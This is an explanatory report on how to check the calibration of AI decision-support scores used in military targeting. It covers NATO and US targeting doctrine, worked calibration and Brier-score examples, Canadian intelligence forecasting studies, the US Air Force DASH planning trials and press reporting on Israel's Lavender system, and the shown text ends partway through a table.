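# Checking the calibration of AI targeting recommendations when outcomes are hidden

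## How targeting recommendations are made, approved and followed up

Military targeting means deciding what to attack, choosing how to attack it, and finding out afterwards what the attack did. Analysts, planners and lawyers do this work, and they have used computers for parts of it for decades. Since about 2017, several armed forces have brought in software that uses machine learning, in which a program learns statistical patterns from many examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

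A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and offers findings or options that a human may accept or reject. Its output is a targeting recommendation when it nominates a person, object or place as a military target, or proposes how to strike one. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, select targets and apply force to them without further human action once someone has switched them on. Israel, Ukraine and the United States have adopted decision-support systems for military use, and China has experimented with them, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a Georgetown University study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026).

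Many recommendations carry a number, such as 0.9 beside a building or a rank beside a name. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. Checking calibration requires the ground truth, meaning the fact the recommendation is about, such as whether the building was in military use when the bomb hit it. In war that fact is often secret or disputed, and sometimes nobody ever observes it.

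### Three kinds of system

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one military system often does not apply to another, because the label "AI" covers programs that do quite different jobs. In targeting, the programs differ most clearly in their outputs.

Image recognition programs label objects in drone video or satellite pictures. They output a class, such as "truck" or "artillery piece", with a position and usually a confidence between 0 and 1. The Pentagon's Project Maven began by using image recognition to get through drone footage that people had been reviewing manually. The label describes an object's appearance, so "truck, 0.9" does not indicate whose truck it is.

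Other systems score people, and they rely more on records than on images. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that reportedly processed metadata from Pakistan's mobile phone network, such as contacts and travel patterns, to find couriers for terrorist organisations. Everyone in the data received a score, and suspected couriers received high ones. Nadibaidze and her co-authors add that such scores were probably only one part of how the Americans identified targets. Israel's Lavender also ranks people, using call patterns, social-media connections and frequent changes of address, according to press accounts summarised by Wood and colleagues. Programs like these estimate a person's status, such as membership of an armed group, which cannot be observed directly in an image.

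Data-fusion platforms combine imagery, intercepted messages, sensor reports and the positions of friendly units. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, an officer who directs artillery and missiles for an army corps gets a report of likely threats, a priority for engaging them, and a suggestion of which units could best do so. The same platform may then draft and send the order. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists target selection and weapons pairing among the tasks that officials and vendors have proposed for such software. Products already on the market perform some of these tasks.

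A rank on a fusion platform is harder to interpret than a label assigned to a truck. A target may rank first because the evidence for it is strong, because it would be important if it were real, or because a launcher is in range. Only the strength of the evidence bears on whether the target is real. The platform may also contain the other kinds of program. MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, runs both image recognition and text analysis, so errors from several models can affect a single entry on an officer's screen.

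### From detection to an approved list

In an invented example, a drone spends several days filming trucks coming and going at a warehouse on the edge of a town. Image recognition labels the trucks as military. A fusion platform links them to intercepted phone calls and lists the warehouse as a probable ammunition store, with a score of 0.9.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes targeting as a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives and guidance. Staff develop targets, then work out which capabilities would have the desired effect on them. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and staff assess the result to inform the next cycle. The warehouse enters this cycle in the second phase, target development.

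The American counterpart, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), describes the paperwork in more detail. Analysts open an electronic folder on each nominated entity, and the entity moves to a list of candidates once its folder meets a set standard. NATO's basic standard has five headings: identification, location, function, significance and description. So the 0.9 on the warehouse should start a file, to which people add other evidence.

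Intelligence staff next carry out quality control, checking that the intelligence is accurate. Operations staff lead validation, which checks whether the target fits the commander's objectives, whether striking it would comply with international law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are accurate and credible. A board chaired by the commander or a delegate then decides, supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff. The lawyer advises and may ask for more intelligence, but the commander remains responsible. Hospitals, schools and other protected sites go on a separate no-strike list.

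American practice has one more step, an optional one called vetting, in which agencies of the wider intelligence community review the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff intend it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation, or that may have both civilian and military uses. They advise against vetting every target because the agencies would run short of capacity, so an ordinary target may never get a second opinion from outside the command that wants to strike it. The agencies' answers are meant to make the risk and uncertainty clear, and they do not bind the commander.

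If the warehouse passes, planners calculate how much of a given weapon would produce the effect they want, a step called weaponeering. They also estimate the collateral damage, the unintended harm to people and property nearby. HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, notes that militaries often use decision-support systems for these two steps and for identification. The commander then approves a prioritised list, which in NATO's terms is a formal order to engage.

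A planned target needs to be checked again at the time of the strike, to confirm that its location is accurate and that hitting it still serves a purpose. Targets that turn up at short notice go through what both doctrines call dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general standards of diligence for these targets, but accept that staff may know less about them before an attack.

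### One nomination, several claims

A target in the American sense is an entity plus a function that it performs for the adversary. FAS, in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes an example from a Pentagon manual: a front company is an entity, shipping lethal aid for a terrorist network is a function, and the two together make a target. The warehouse needs both parts too, and to act on the nomination a commander has to accept at least four separate claims:

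- The objects are what the software labels them as. The trucks might be army surplus that a grain merchant bought.
- Enemy forces use the building, and use it for ammunition. The trucks might be military and the drivers might be stopping for fuel next door.
- The information is current. The enemy might have emptied the store on Tuesday, with the strike set for Thursday.
- Staff know which civilians are present. A displaced family might be sleeping in the back office.

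Any one of these can be wrong while the other three are right, and different people check them. When the U.S. Department of Defense revised its instruction on collateral damage, it clarified that the analyst who estimates the damage is not primarily responsible for positive identification. That analyst can correctly estimate the blast and fragment damage around a building that was misidentified as a military target and actually holds grain.

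Suppose each of the four claims has a 0.9 chance of being true. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. In practice, errors often share a cause, such as one bad source. When errors are not independent, the chance can be as high as 0.9 if the claims always fail together, and as low as 0.6 if no two ever do. An officer who reads the 0.9 on the screen as the chance that the whole case for the strike is sound could be badly mistaken, even if that figure was accurate for the one claim the software scored.

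### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. NATO explains "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, with the information reasonably available. The duty therefore grows with the means available, so a staff with two days and a drone overhead has to do more to check the warehouse than a patrol under fire. Commanders should also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

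Armed forces put this duty into practice through "positive identification". NATO defines this as recognising an entity from characteristics observed by sight, electronic signals, biometric data or other technical means, with "reasonable certainty" that it is a valid military objective. Positive identification has two components, function and location. The number of civilians nearby falls under a different rule, proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm in relation to the military advantage.

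Neither phrase has an agreed numerical value. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the matter as a threshold at which an attacker is "certain enough", and offer a framework for thinking about the uncertainty itself. Corn, in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, looks to American constitutional law on searches for a way to express how much information a reasonable targeting decision needs.

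Allies have also disagreed about what to do when it is unclear whether an object is a military target. NATO's doctrine contains a presumption that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as the warehouse, is not contributing to military action. When the alliance issued that text in 2021, the United States entered a reservation, denying that customary law contains such a presumption and objecting that the presumption might require more certainty than combat allows. So no legal rule makes a score of 0.9 sufficient and 0.8 too low. A score has no legal force of its own and is one piece of information that a commander may or may not be reasonable to rely on.

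### Who approves, and how fast

A human is in the loop when no strike takes place until a person approves it, and on the loop when a person supervises the system and the strike goes ahead unless they intervene.

The procedure for the warehouse involves humans at several points, and officials describe current practice in the same way. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. That can be true whether they weigh each recommendation carefully or approve it with little thought.

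An officer who receives 240 nominations in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, if they take no breaks. That is enough time to see that a set of coordinates falls on a listed hospital, but far too little to find out whether a warehouse holds ammunition. If the officer studies 20 nominations properly and signs for the whole list, then on paper a person has approved 240 targets. But for the other 220, the software's choice stood because nobody noticed a reason to stop it, which is how a human-on-the-loop arrangement works.

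There is pressure towards long lists. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 a US Army corps using Maven's software needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the volume of work were the same, each person would now be responsible for a hundred times as much of it. Part of the reduction in staff presumably comes from removing chores such as retyping data between systems, which never needed much judgement, so the ratio alone does not prove that anyone thinks less about each target.

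Nadibaidze and colleagues conclude that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement, and they describe a continuing concern that people will become "rubber stamps". Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, warn more broadly that the way these AI systems work may erode the human judgement they are meant to support.

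### After the strike

If the commander approves the strike and a bomb hits the warehouse, staff then carry out a battle damage assessment, the military's own estimate of what the weapon hit and with what effect. NATO uses the American definition, which has three layers. Physical assessment covers damage to the building, such as whether the roof came down. Functional assessment covers whether anyone could still store and issue ammunition there. Target system assessment covers whether the enemy's overall supply of ammunition has suffered. Other staff assess how well the munition performed and document the actual collateral damage, and NATO's assessment phase is also supposed to include a way of tracking civilian casualties. The method remains in use; the Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) trains American personnel in it over five days.

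The three layers of assessment measure the effect of a strike, and they start from the description already in the target folder. An analyst judging whether an ammunition store can still function will naturally assume that the building was one. From the air, a collapsed roof looks much the same whether the building held shells or grain. A chain of large secondary explosions would be good evidence that the nomination was correct, but their absence proves little, since the enemy may have emptied the building the night before. A staff can complete the assessment, record the target as destroyed and take it off the list without anyone revisiting the original confidence score of 0.9.

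Even someone who went back, dug through the rubble and found grain would have learned little about the software from that one building, because a score of 0.9 allows for being wrong one time in ten.

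## What calibration means for a targeting score

To find out whether a score of 0.9 deserves belief, someone has to collect many nominations that the software scored 0.9 and count how many were right. If about 90 in every 100 were, the software is calibrated at that score. For the whole range of scores, statisticians write the condition as

P(correct | score = s) = s

P is a probability, here the share of cases over a long run. "Correct" means that the recommendation matches ground truth, which for the warehouse means that enemy forces kept ammunition there. The vertical bar means "among the cases where", and s is any score the software can give, from 0 to 1. The equation has to hold at every s, so 60 percent of buildings scored 0.6 should be in military use, and 10 percent of those scored 0.1.

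The equation applies to one claim at a time, such as "these trucks are military". It also applies to one set of cases at a time, because a program calibrated on last year's nominations may not be calibrated in new conditions.

### Accuracy, precision and discrimination

Three other measures are often mistaken for calibration. Accuracy is the share of all the system's verdicts that are right, including those on buildings it did not nominate. Precision is the share of nominated targets that are truly what the system says they are. Discrimination is how well the scores rank true targets above false ones. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly picked true target scores higher than a randomly picked false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

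Take 1,000 invented buildings, of which 400 are in military use, and a staff that nominates every building scoring above 0.5. Software could score them in any of these ways:

| How the software scores the buildings | Accuracy | Precision | Discrimination | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for every building | 60% | no nominations | 0.5 | perfect |
| 0.9 for each military building, 0.6 for each civilian one | 40% | 40% | 1.0 | bad |
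| 0.95 for 40 military buildings, 0.1 for all the others | 64% | 100% | 0.55 | bad |

If 40 percent of buildings are military, software that gives every building this base rate as its score, 0.4, is perfectly calibrated, because 40 percent of the buildings with that score are military. It is also useless to an officer, because the scores don't distinguish one building from another. *Metacognition about the past and future* notes a similar problem in psychology experiments, where people who must rate their chance of success before each trial do best, in stable conditions, by giving their average success rate every time.

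The software that scores military buildings 0.9 and civilian ones 0.6 has poor accuracy and precision at a cut-off of 0.5, but its scores separate the two groups completely. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 would make every nomination correct. The program with 100 percent precision missed 360 of the 400 military buildings. High accuracy can be misleading too, because a program that never nominates anything is 99 percent accurate if only 10 buildings in 1,000 are military.

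An officer deciding about a single building needs discrimination to tell it from its neighbours. The officer then needs calibration to judge how much doubt remains and whether to send another drone to look.

### Measuring calibration

Now suppose that a more ordinary program scores the same 1,000 buildings, and that inspectors later visit every one of them.

| Score | Buildings | In military use | Share in military use | Gap |
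|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 0.10 | 0 |

A reliability diagram plots these figures, with the score on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. If a program is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the points for 0.1 and 0.4 lie on it and the points for 0.7 and 0.9 lie below it, which means the program is overconfident about the buildings it rates highest. If those two points were above the diagonal, the program would be underconfident about those buildings.

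Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each band:

(200 × 0.10 + 200 × 0.10 + 200 × 0 + 400 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.04

The average error is only four percentage points, but all of it comes from the 400 buildings that score above 0.5, the ones the staff would nominate. Their average score is 0.8, so a commander who trusted the scores would expect 80 mistakes among them, but the list contains 120.

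Calibration error also depends on how the analyst groups the scores into bands. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* reports that a related measure for one set of crowd forecasts fell from 0.0043 to 0.0015 when the bands widened from one percentage point to five. A calibration error is therefore hard to compare with others unless it is reported with its bands.

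The Brier score needs no bands. For each case it takes the score f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the building is military and 0 if it is not, and averages the squared differences:

B = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

A military building scored 0.9 adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a civilian one scored 0.9 adds 0.81. Over all 1,000 buildings the average comes to 0.168. Lower is better, but a single figure does not show whether the trouble lies in calibration or in discrimination. For that, statisticians do go back to the bands and split the score into parts:

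Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration term

- Variance is the base rate times one minus the base rate, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It measures how uncertain the cases are and owes nothing to the software.
- Discrimination is the weighted average of the squared distance between each band's share and the base rate: (200 × 0.4² + 200 × 0.2² + 200 × 0² + 400 × 0.3²) / 1,000 = 0.076. (The ranking measure used earlier gives this program 0.82.)
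- The calibration term is the weighted average of the squared gaps: (200 × 0.1² + 200 × 0.1²) / 1,000 = 0.004.

The overconfident program's score is 0.24 − 0.076 + 0.004 = 0.168. Software that gives every building 0.4 has discrimination and calibration terms of zero, so it scores 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the overconfident program does much better than the perfectly calibrated one.

Its overconfidence is also easy to correct. Once the inspectors have reported, relabelling 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.7 as 0.6 lowers the Brier score to 0.164. This does not improve discrimination, which improves only with better evidence or a better model. Relabelling also depends entirely on the inspectors' visits, which may not happen after a real strike.

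### When a good average hides a bad district

A program's scores can be calibrated across a whole theatre of war but miscalibrated in every part of it. Suppose the program gives a score of 0.9 to 1,000 buildings, and 900 of them are military, as calibration requires. In open country, 760 of the 800 buildings are military, or 95 percent. In a city, 140 of the other 200 are military, or 70 percent. The officer responsible for the city sees a score of 0.9 on each nomination, but three in ten of the nominated buildings are not military.

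Calibration can also differ between classes of target. A score of 0.9 might be too low for artillery pieces, which have a distinctive shape, and much too high for command posts, which can look like an ordinary house with a few cars outside. If most of the nominations are artillery, the overall calibration figure will look fine despite the error on command posts.

The remedy is to require the equation to hold within each group g as well:

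P(correct | score = s, group = g) = s

No one can check calibration for every possible group, so someone has to choose which groups to check. The obvious candidates are those where a mistake would kill the most civilians and those where the software had the least training data. Each chosen group then needs its own verified cases.

### How many verified cases it takes

If a program claims to be right 90 percent of the time at a given score and is really right 80 percent of the time, how many nominations must someone verify to notice? The usual calculation fixes two risks beforehand. A two-sided 5 percent test raises a false alarm in 5 percent of checks when the software really is right 90 percent of the time. A power of 80 percent means that the check catches the problem four times in five when the true figure is 80 percent. These choices correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula:

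n = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]²

The numerator is 0.588 + 0.337 = 0.925. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 85.5, so the checker needs 86 verified cases in that one score band.

Other reasonable choices require larger samples. The US standards institute NIST uses the same pair of rates in a factory example, where defects rise from 10 to 20 percent. With a one-sided test and 90 percent power, it calculates a sample size of 102, or 112 with a correction for small samples. The manual for the statistics package Stata describes a variant, the Wald test, that calculates the margin of error from the suspected rate instead of the claimed one. With the targeting figures, that variant requires a sample of 126.

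Smaller gaps take far more cases to detect. Telling 90 percent from 85 percent takes 316 cases. Gaps are also harder to detect at middling scores, and telling 70 percent from 60 percent takes 172. Checking four score bands in three districts for three classes of target requires 36 separate checks, or about 3,100 verified cases even at 86 per check.

A calibration check on too few cases proves little in either direction. Suppose a staff verifies 20 nominations scored 0.9 and finds 16 correct, or 80 percent. A perfectly calibrated program would do that badly or worse about 13 percent of the time, so the shortfall is only weak evidence of miscalibration. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If 86 nominations trace to one informant, they may be right or wrong together, and would then provide little more evidence than a single case.

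### Intelligence forecasts, where someone kept score

Calibration can be measured in intelligence work when the outcomes become known. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined reports that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. In the internal versions, the analysts gave each forecast one of nine probabilities, from 0 to 10 out of 10. One analyst gave a 1 out of 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

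The reports contained 3,881 judgements, including 2,315 unconditional forecasts, of which 1,943 had numbers. Two outside experts established what had happened. Each coded a separate set, but both also coded the same 50 forecasts as a check and agreed on 90 percent of them. For about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers, they could not reach a clear yes or no, usually because the wording was too loose or the evidence was mixed. After a few further exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

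The analysts did very well, with 94 percent of their forecasts on the right side of 0.5 and a score of 0.94 on the ranking measure of discrimination. Their Brier score was 0.074, which is the variance of 0.240 minus a discrimination term of 0.182 plus a calibration term of 0.016. The variance is the same as for the invented buildings, so the other two terms can be compared directly. The analysts' calibration term was four times as large as the invented program's 0.004, but their forecasts were still much more useful because they separated events from non-events much better.

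The miscalibration was mostly underconfidence. Events that the analysts called likely happened more often than forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. These errors cancelled in the average, so the mean forecast was within about one percentage point of the base rate, even though the typical gap between forecast and frequency was 12.7 points. Underconfidence was also worse on harder forecasts (a median of 0.106) than on easier ones (0.044). Mandel and Barnes could reduce the typical gap to 4.6 points by making each forecast more extreme, for example by changing 0.75 to 0.9. They fitted and tested this rule on the same forecasts, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. They warn other organisations against copying the rule without first studying their own forecasts.

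Excluding some forecasts seems to have had little effect on the result. When Mandel and Barnes put the ambiguous cases back with partial outcomes, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. In a second check, they counted forecasts without numbers as fifty-fifty, and the score was 0.097.

Later studies reached similar results. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 3,622 forecasts. They could translate words such as "likely" into numbers for 2,013 of them, and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence. The other 1,609 used language too vague to score. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* covers ten open-source products, including the declassified judgements of two US National Intelligence Estimates, and describes them as reasonably calibrated. Mandel and Irwin (2021) review about a decade of the Canadian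 research in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. They report that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, and that accuracy suffers substantially when readers supply their own meanings for words like "likely".

These good results can't be assumed to hold for targeting. Wars and elections are public events, and a forecast in an internal report did not destroy the evidence needed to check it, as a strike can. Mandel and Barnes also left out the quarter of judgements that explained past or current events, and a claim that a building holds ammunition today seems closer to those than to a forecast. Their study does show that an ordinary government office can record numerical forecasts at the time and have outsiders compare them with outcomes.

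### Plans and the enemy's intentions

So far we have treated a recommendation as a claim about the world, but decision-support systems also recommend actions. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that calibration and similar standards help least with recommended actions. Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, accepts that reliability is a sensible test for a program that identifies enemy vehicles, because a person can in principle check the answer and retrain the model if it was wrong.

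Pfaff argues that nobody can know in advance whether a plan, prediction or assessment of enemy intent is correct, and that people may still dispute it afterwards. A failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can bring closer, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), the longer monograph behind the article, adds that the output of large language models often has no underlying reality to compare it with, or none that operators can access.

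His alternative is "fit". In each cycle, commanders and staff would ask whether the people and machines together present the relevant information clearly, produce plausible explanations that suit the context, and revise them as feedback arrives.

The argument is much stronger for plans than for predictions. Calibration requires only that a forecast's outcome become known eventually, not that anyone know it in advance. The Canadian forecast about two countries going to war concerned a decision by foreign governments, but it could still be scored six months later. Whether a brigade intends to attack is hard to settle, so a staff can instead ask its software whether the brigade will attack by Friday, which is easy to check afterward.

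A plan is neither true nor false, but anyone with enough outcomes can check the calibration of the claims it contains, such as that the aircraft has enough fuel or that the missile has a 0.8 chance of destroying the launcher. Scoring the claim "this is the best plan" would require knowing how the rejected plans would have gone, and nobody carried them out. Forecasts of the form "if we do this, the enemy will do that" have the same problem whenever the "if" never happens. Mandel and Barnes excluded such conditional forecasts, which made up 15 percent of all the judgements they collected.

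Pfaff is right that calibration does not apply to choices between plans. But where there is a fact to find, fit is a poor substitute for calibration. Inferring an ammunition store from trucks and phone calls is plausible, coherent and suited to its context, but the building may actually contain grain.

### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams had about two weeks to build planning tools, which military crews then tried in simulated battles.

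DASH-2, held in July with six companies and one Air Force team, was about choosing a weapon for a target that the scenario had already identified. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with humans. But Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that not all the plans were viable. He gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for cloudy weather.

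The 6,000 solutions answered only about 20 problems, some 300 to each. For judging how such a tool would do on new problems, the sample is closer to 20 than to 6,000, because a program that fails to account for cloud will get a whole batch wrong. The Department of War's own account also suggests that errors share causes. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

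In DASH-3, in September, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain and the competing software tools drew up courses of action, which are sequences of steps to carry out a commander's intent. According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, the best software reached 97 percent "viability and tactical validity", while 48 percent of the human plans passed.

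Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Humans and machines received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, but the company whose tool scored 97 percent had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the narrative text for its software beforehand. The comparison is also between the best tool, selected after the experiment, and the humans as a group.

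Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force, which was also running the trial, evaluated whether the plans were viable. Henley's account doesn't give the judges' names, the rules for passing a plan, or the number of plans behind either percentage. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) mentions an assessment team that compared crews with and without the tools at DASH-1, the spring trial. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a follow-up trial in May 2026 in which the operators acted as "expert evaluators" while the developers sat directly behind them. The DASH-3 judges presumably compared each plan with the briefing package, including its tables of how likely each weapon was to defeat a given target, and no one flew the plans against a real enemy.

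The 97 percent is therefore a pass rate, similar to precision but with the judges' opinion in place of ground truth. It cannot be a measure of calibration, because calibration compares outcomes with stated confidence, and the Air Force published no confidence for any plan. With the same pass rate, the software would have been calibrated to the judges' verdicts on average if it had given every plan a confidence of 0.97, but badly underconfident if it had given every plan 0.6.

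Viability also leaves out whether the target is real: a plan for bombing the warehouse could pass every check with nothing inside but grain.

A modest change would have made DASH-3 a calibration test of the planning step. Each tool and each human crew could have recorded beforehand the probability that its plan would pass. Judges who did not know which plans came from machines could then have marked the plans against written rules. Such a test gets harder as the scenarios become more open-ended. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says that crews in the latest trial face ambiguous problems and must decide "when there is no perfect answer".

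## Reported battlefield use and the accuracy figures attached to it

The best-known accuracy figure for a targeting system in a real war is the 90 percent that journalists reported for Lavender, the Israeli program that ranks people in Gaza. Wood and colleagues note that information about Lavender comes mainly from reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts. The figure therefore relies on what a few officers said about an internal check that no outsider has seen.

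### Lavender, as the officers described it

The first detailed account was *‘Lavender’* (2024), which +972 Magazine produced with its partner site Local Call. It draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

By their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and then looked for them among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100, and a high rating made a person a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said the number changed all the time because it depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative.

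The 37,000 figure has changed slightly as it has been retold. B. gave it as a maximum, but Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, gives it as a minimum, "at least 37,000" recommendations in the first six weeks. Neither version is a count of people the army attacked.

Before the war, Lavender had been an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of the time. The army then gave sweeping approval to use the list. Officers no longer had to find out why the program had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence it had used.

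The only remaining check on junior targets was to confirm that the person was a man, because the army believed the armed wings had no women. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day, often just listening to a voice. He said the check was brief partly because more targets were needed and partly because, in his experience, the program had been right most of the time.

The officers disagree on some points. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs, which would put most of it before or around the time of the sample. Another said that the tracking lists did not include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, when ground brigades entered Gaza. It is therefore unclear how many strikes were authorised partly on the basis of the 90 percent figure.

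### The military's reply and the later reporting

The Guardian published its own report, *‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), on the same day. It describes an AI-powered database that at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets by their apparent links to Hamas. The title is a remark that B. also made to +972 Magazine, so the two reports share at least some testimony and are not independent confirmations. Fortune (2024), which summarised the story a day later, said it could not verify the unnamed sources' accounts.

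In a written reply to the Guardian, the Israeli military (IDF) denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict who might be one. It said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that officers must assess the expected civilian harm for each one. The IDF did not mention the sample or the 90 percent figure, and gave no other error rate.

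In 2023, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University that is hard to reconcile with the claim about prediction. +972 Magazine obtained the footage and slides. The officer described a program that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to people on lists of known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He was describing its use in May 2021, and he stressed that people make the decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the army had such a tool, but it does not show how officers treated its output in late 2023.

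The claim about procedure and much of what the officers said can both be true, because a directive can require an independent examination that a unit under pressure skips. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

In December 2024, The Washington Post published an investigation based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Its sources confirmed that Lavender, developed in 2020, scores people on how likely they are to belong to a militant group, but they described more human checking than earlier reports had. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war, and they took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, its counterpart for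 buildings. A rule had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the army cut that to one at the start of the war.

Given these details, it would be wrong to say that every Israeli review lasted 20 seconds, but they do not show that the earlier report was false. The Post's sources also said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. One soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another person said that the army first halved the intelligence work, which he thought acceptable in a war, and "then they sometimes cut all the work".

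The two reports probably describe different units, weeks and ranks of target. Reviewing 37,000 names for three minutes each takes 1,850 hours, or about six hours for each of 300 soldiers. At five hours a name, each soldier would need more than 600 hours, which is almost 26 days without sleep. The same people also had to vet the Gospel's output. They could plausibly have reviewed some names at length, but not the whole list within the first weeks.

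Researchers writing about the case have mostly left the factual question open. Andersin calls the reporting highly limited and difficult to verify. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, describes the factual basis of the +972 article as debated and uses the article as an illustration, without implying that the army used the systems as it describes. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection.

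### What the 10 percent counts

If the officers described the sample correctly, the 90 percent figure measures precision, the share of Lavender's selections that were right, because staff drew the sample from people the program had selected. The press usually calls the figure accuracy, but it cannot be the share of all Lavender's verdicts that were right. If Lavender were wrong about 10 percent of the 2.3 million people in Gaza, it would have made 230,000 mistakes, six times the number of names on the list.

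The 10 percent is the share of flagged people whom the program wrongly flagged, whereas statisticians define the false-positive rate as the share of all non-militants wrongly flagged. If 3,700 of the 37,000 people flagged were wrongly included, the false-positive rate would be about 0.16 percent, because the denominator includes nearly everyone in Gaza. An army could truthfully quote either figure for the same list, although one is about sixty times the other. The legal literature sometimes confuses the two measures. Wolf defines the false-positive rate as statisticians do, but in a later example he treats a 99 percent chance that a flagged person is a real target as a false-positive rate of 1 in 100.

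Random sampling is a real strength of the reported check. Reviewing only the strikes that went well, or only the people whom analysts already knew, would have given a much less useful number. The remaining uncertainty from sampling follows from the usual formula for a 95 percent interval, where p is the observed error rate and n the number of people checked:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.10 and n = 300, the margin is 3.4 percentage points, so the error rate could plausibly lie between about 7 and 13 percent. Other readings of "several hundred" would give similar ranges.

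| People checked | 95 percent interval for the error rate | Wrong names on a list of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.8 to 14.2 percent | 2,200 to 5,200 |
| 300 | 6.6 to 13.4 percent | 2,400 to 5,000 |
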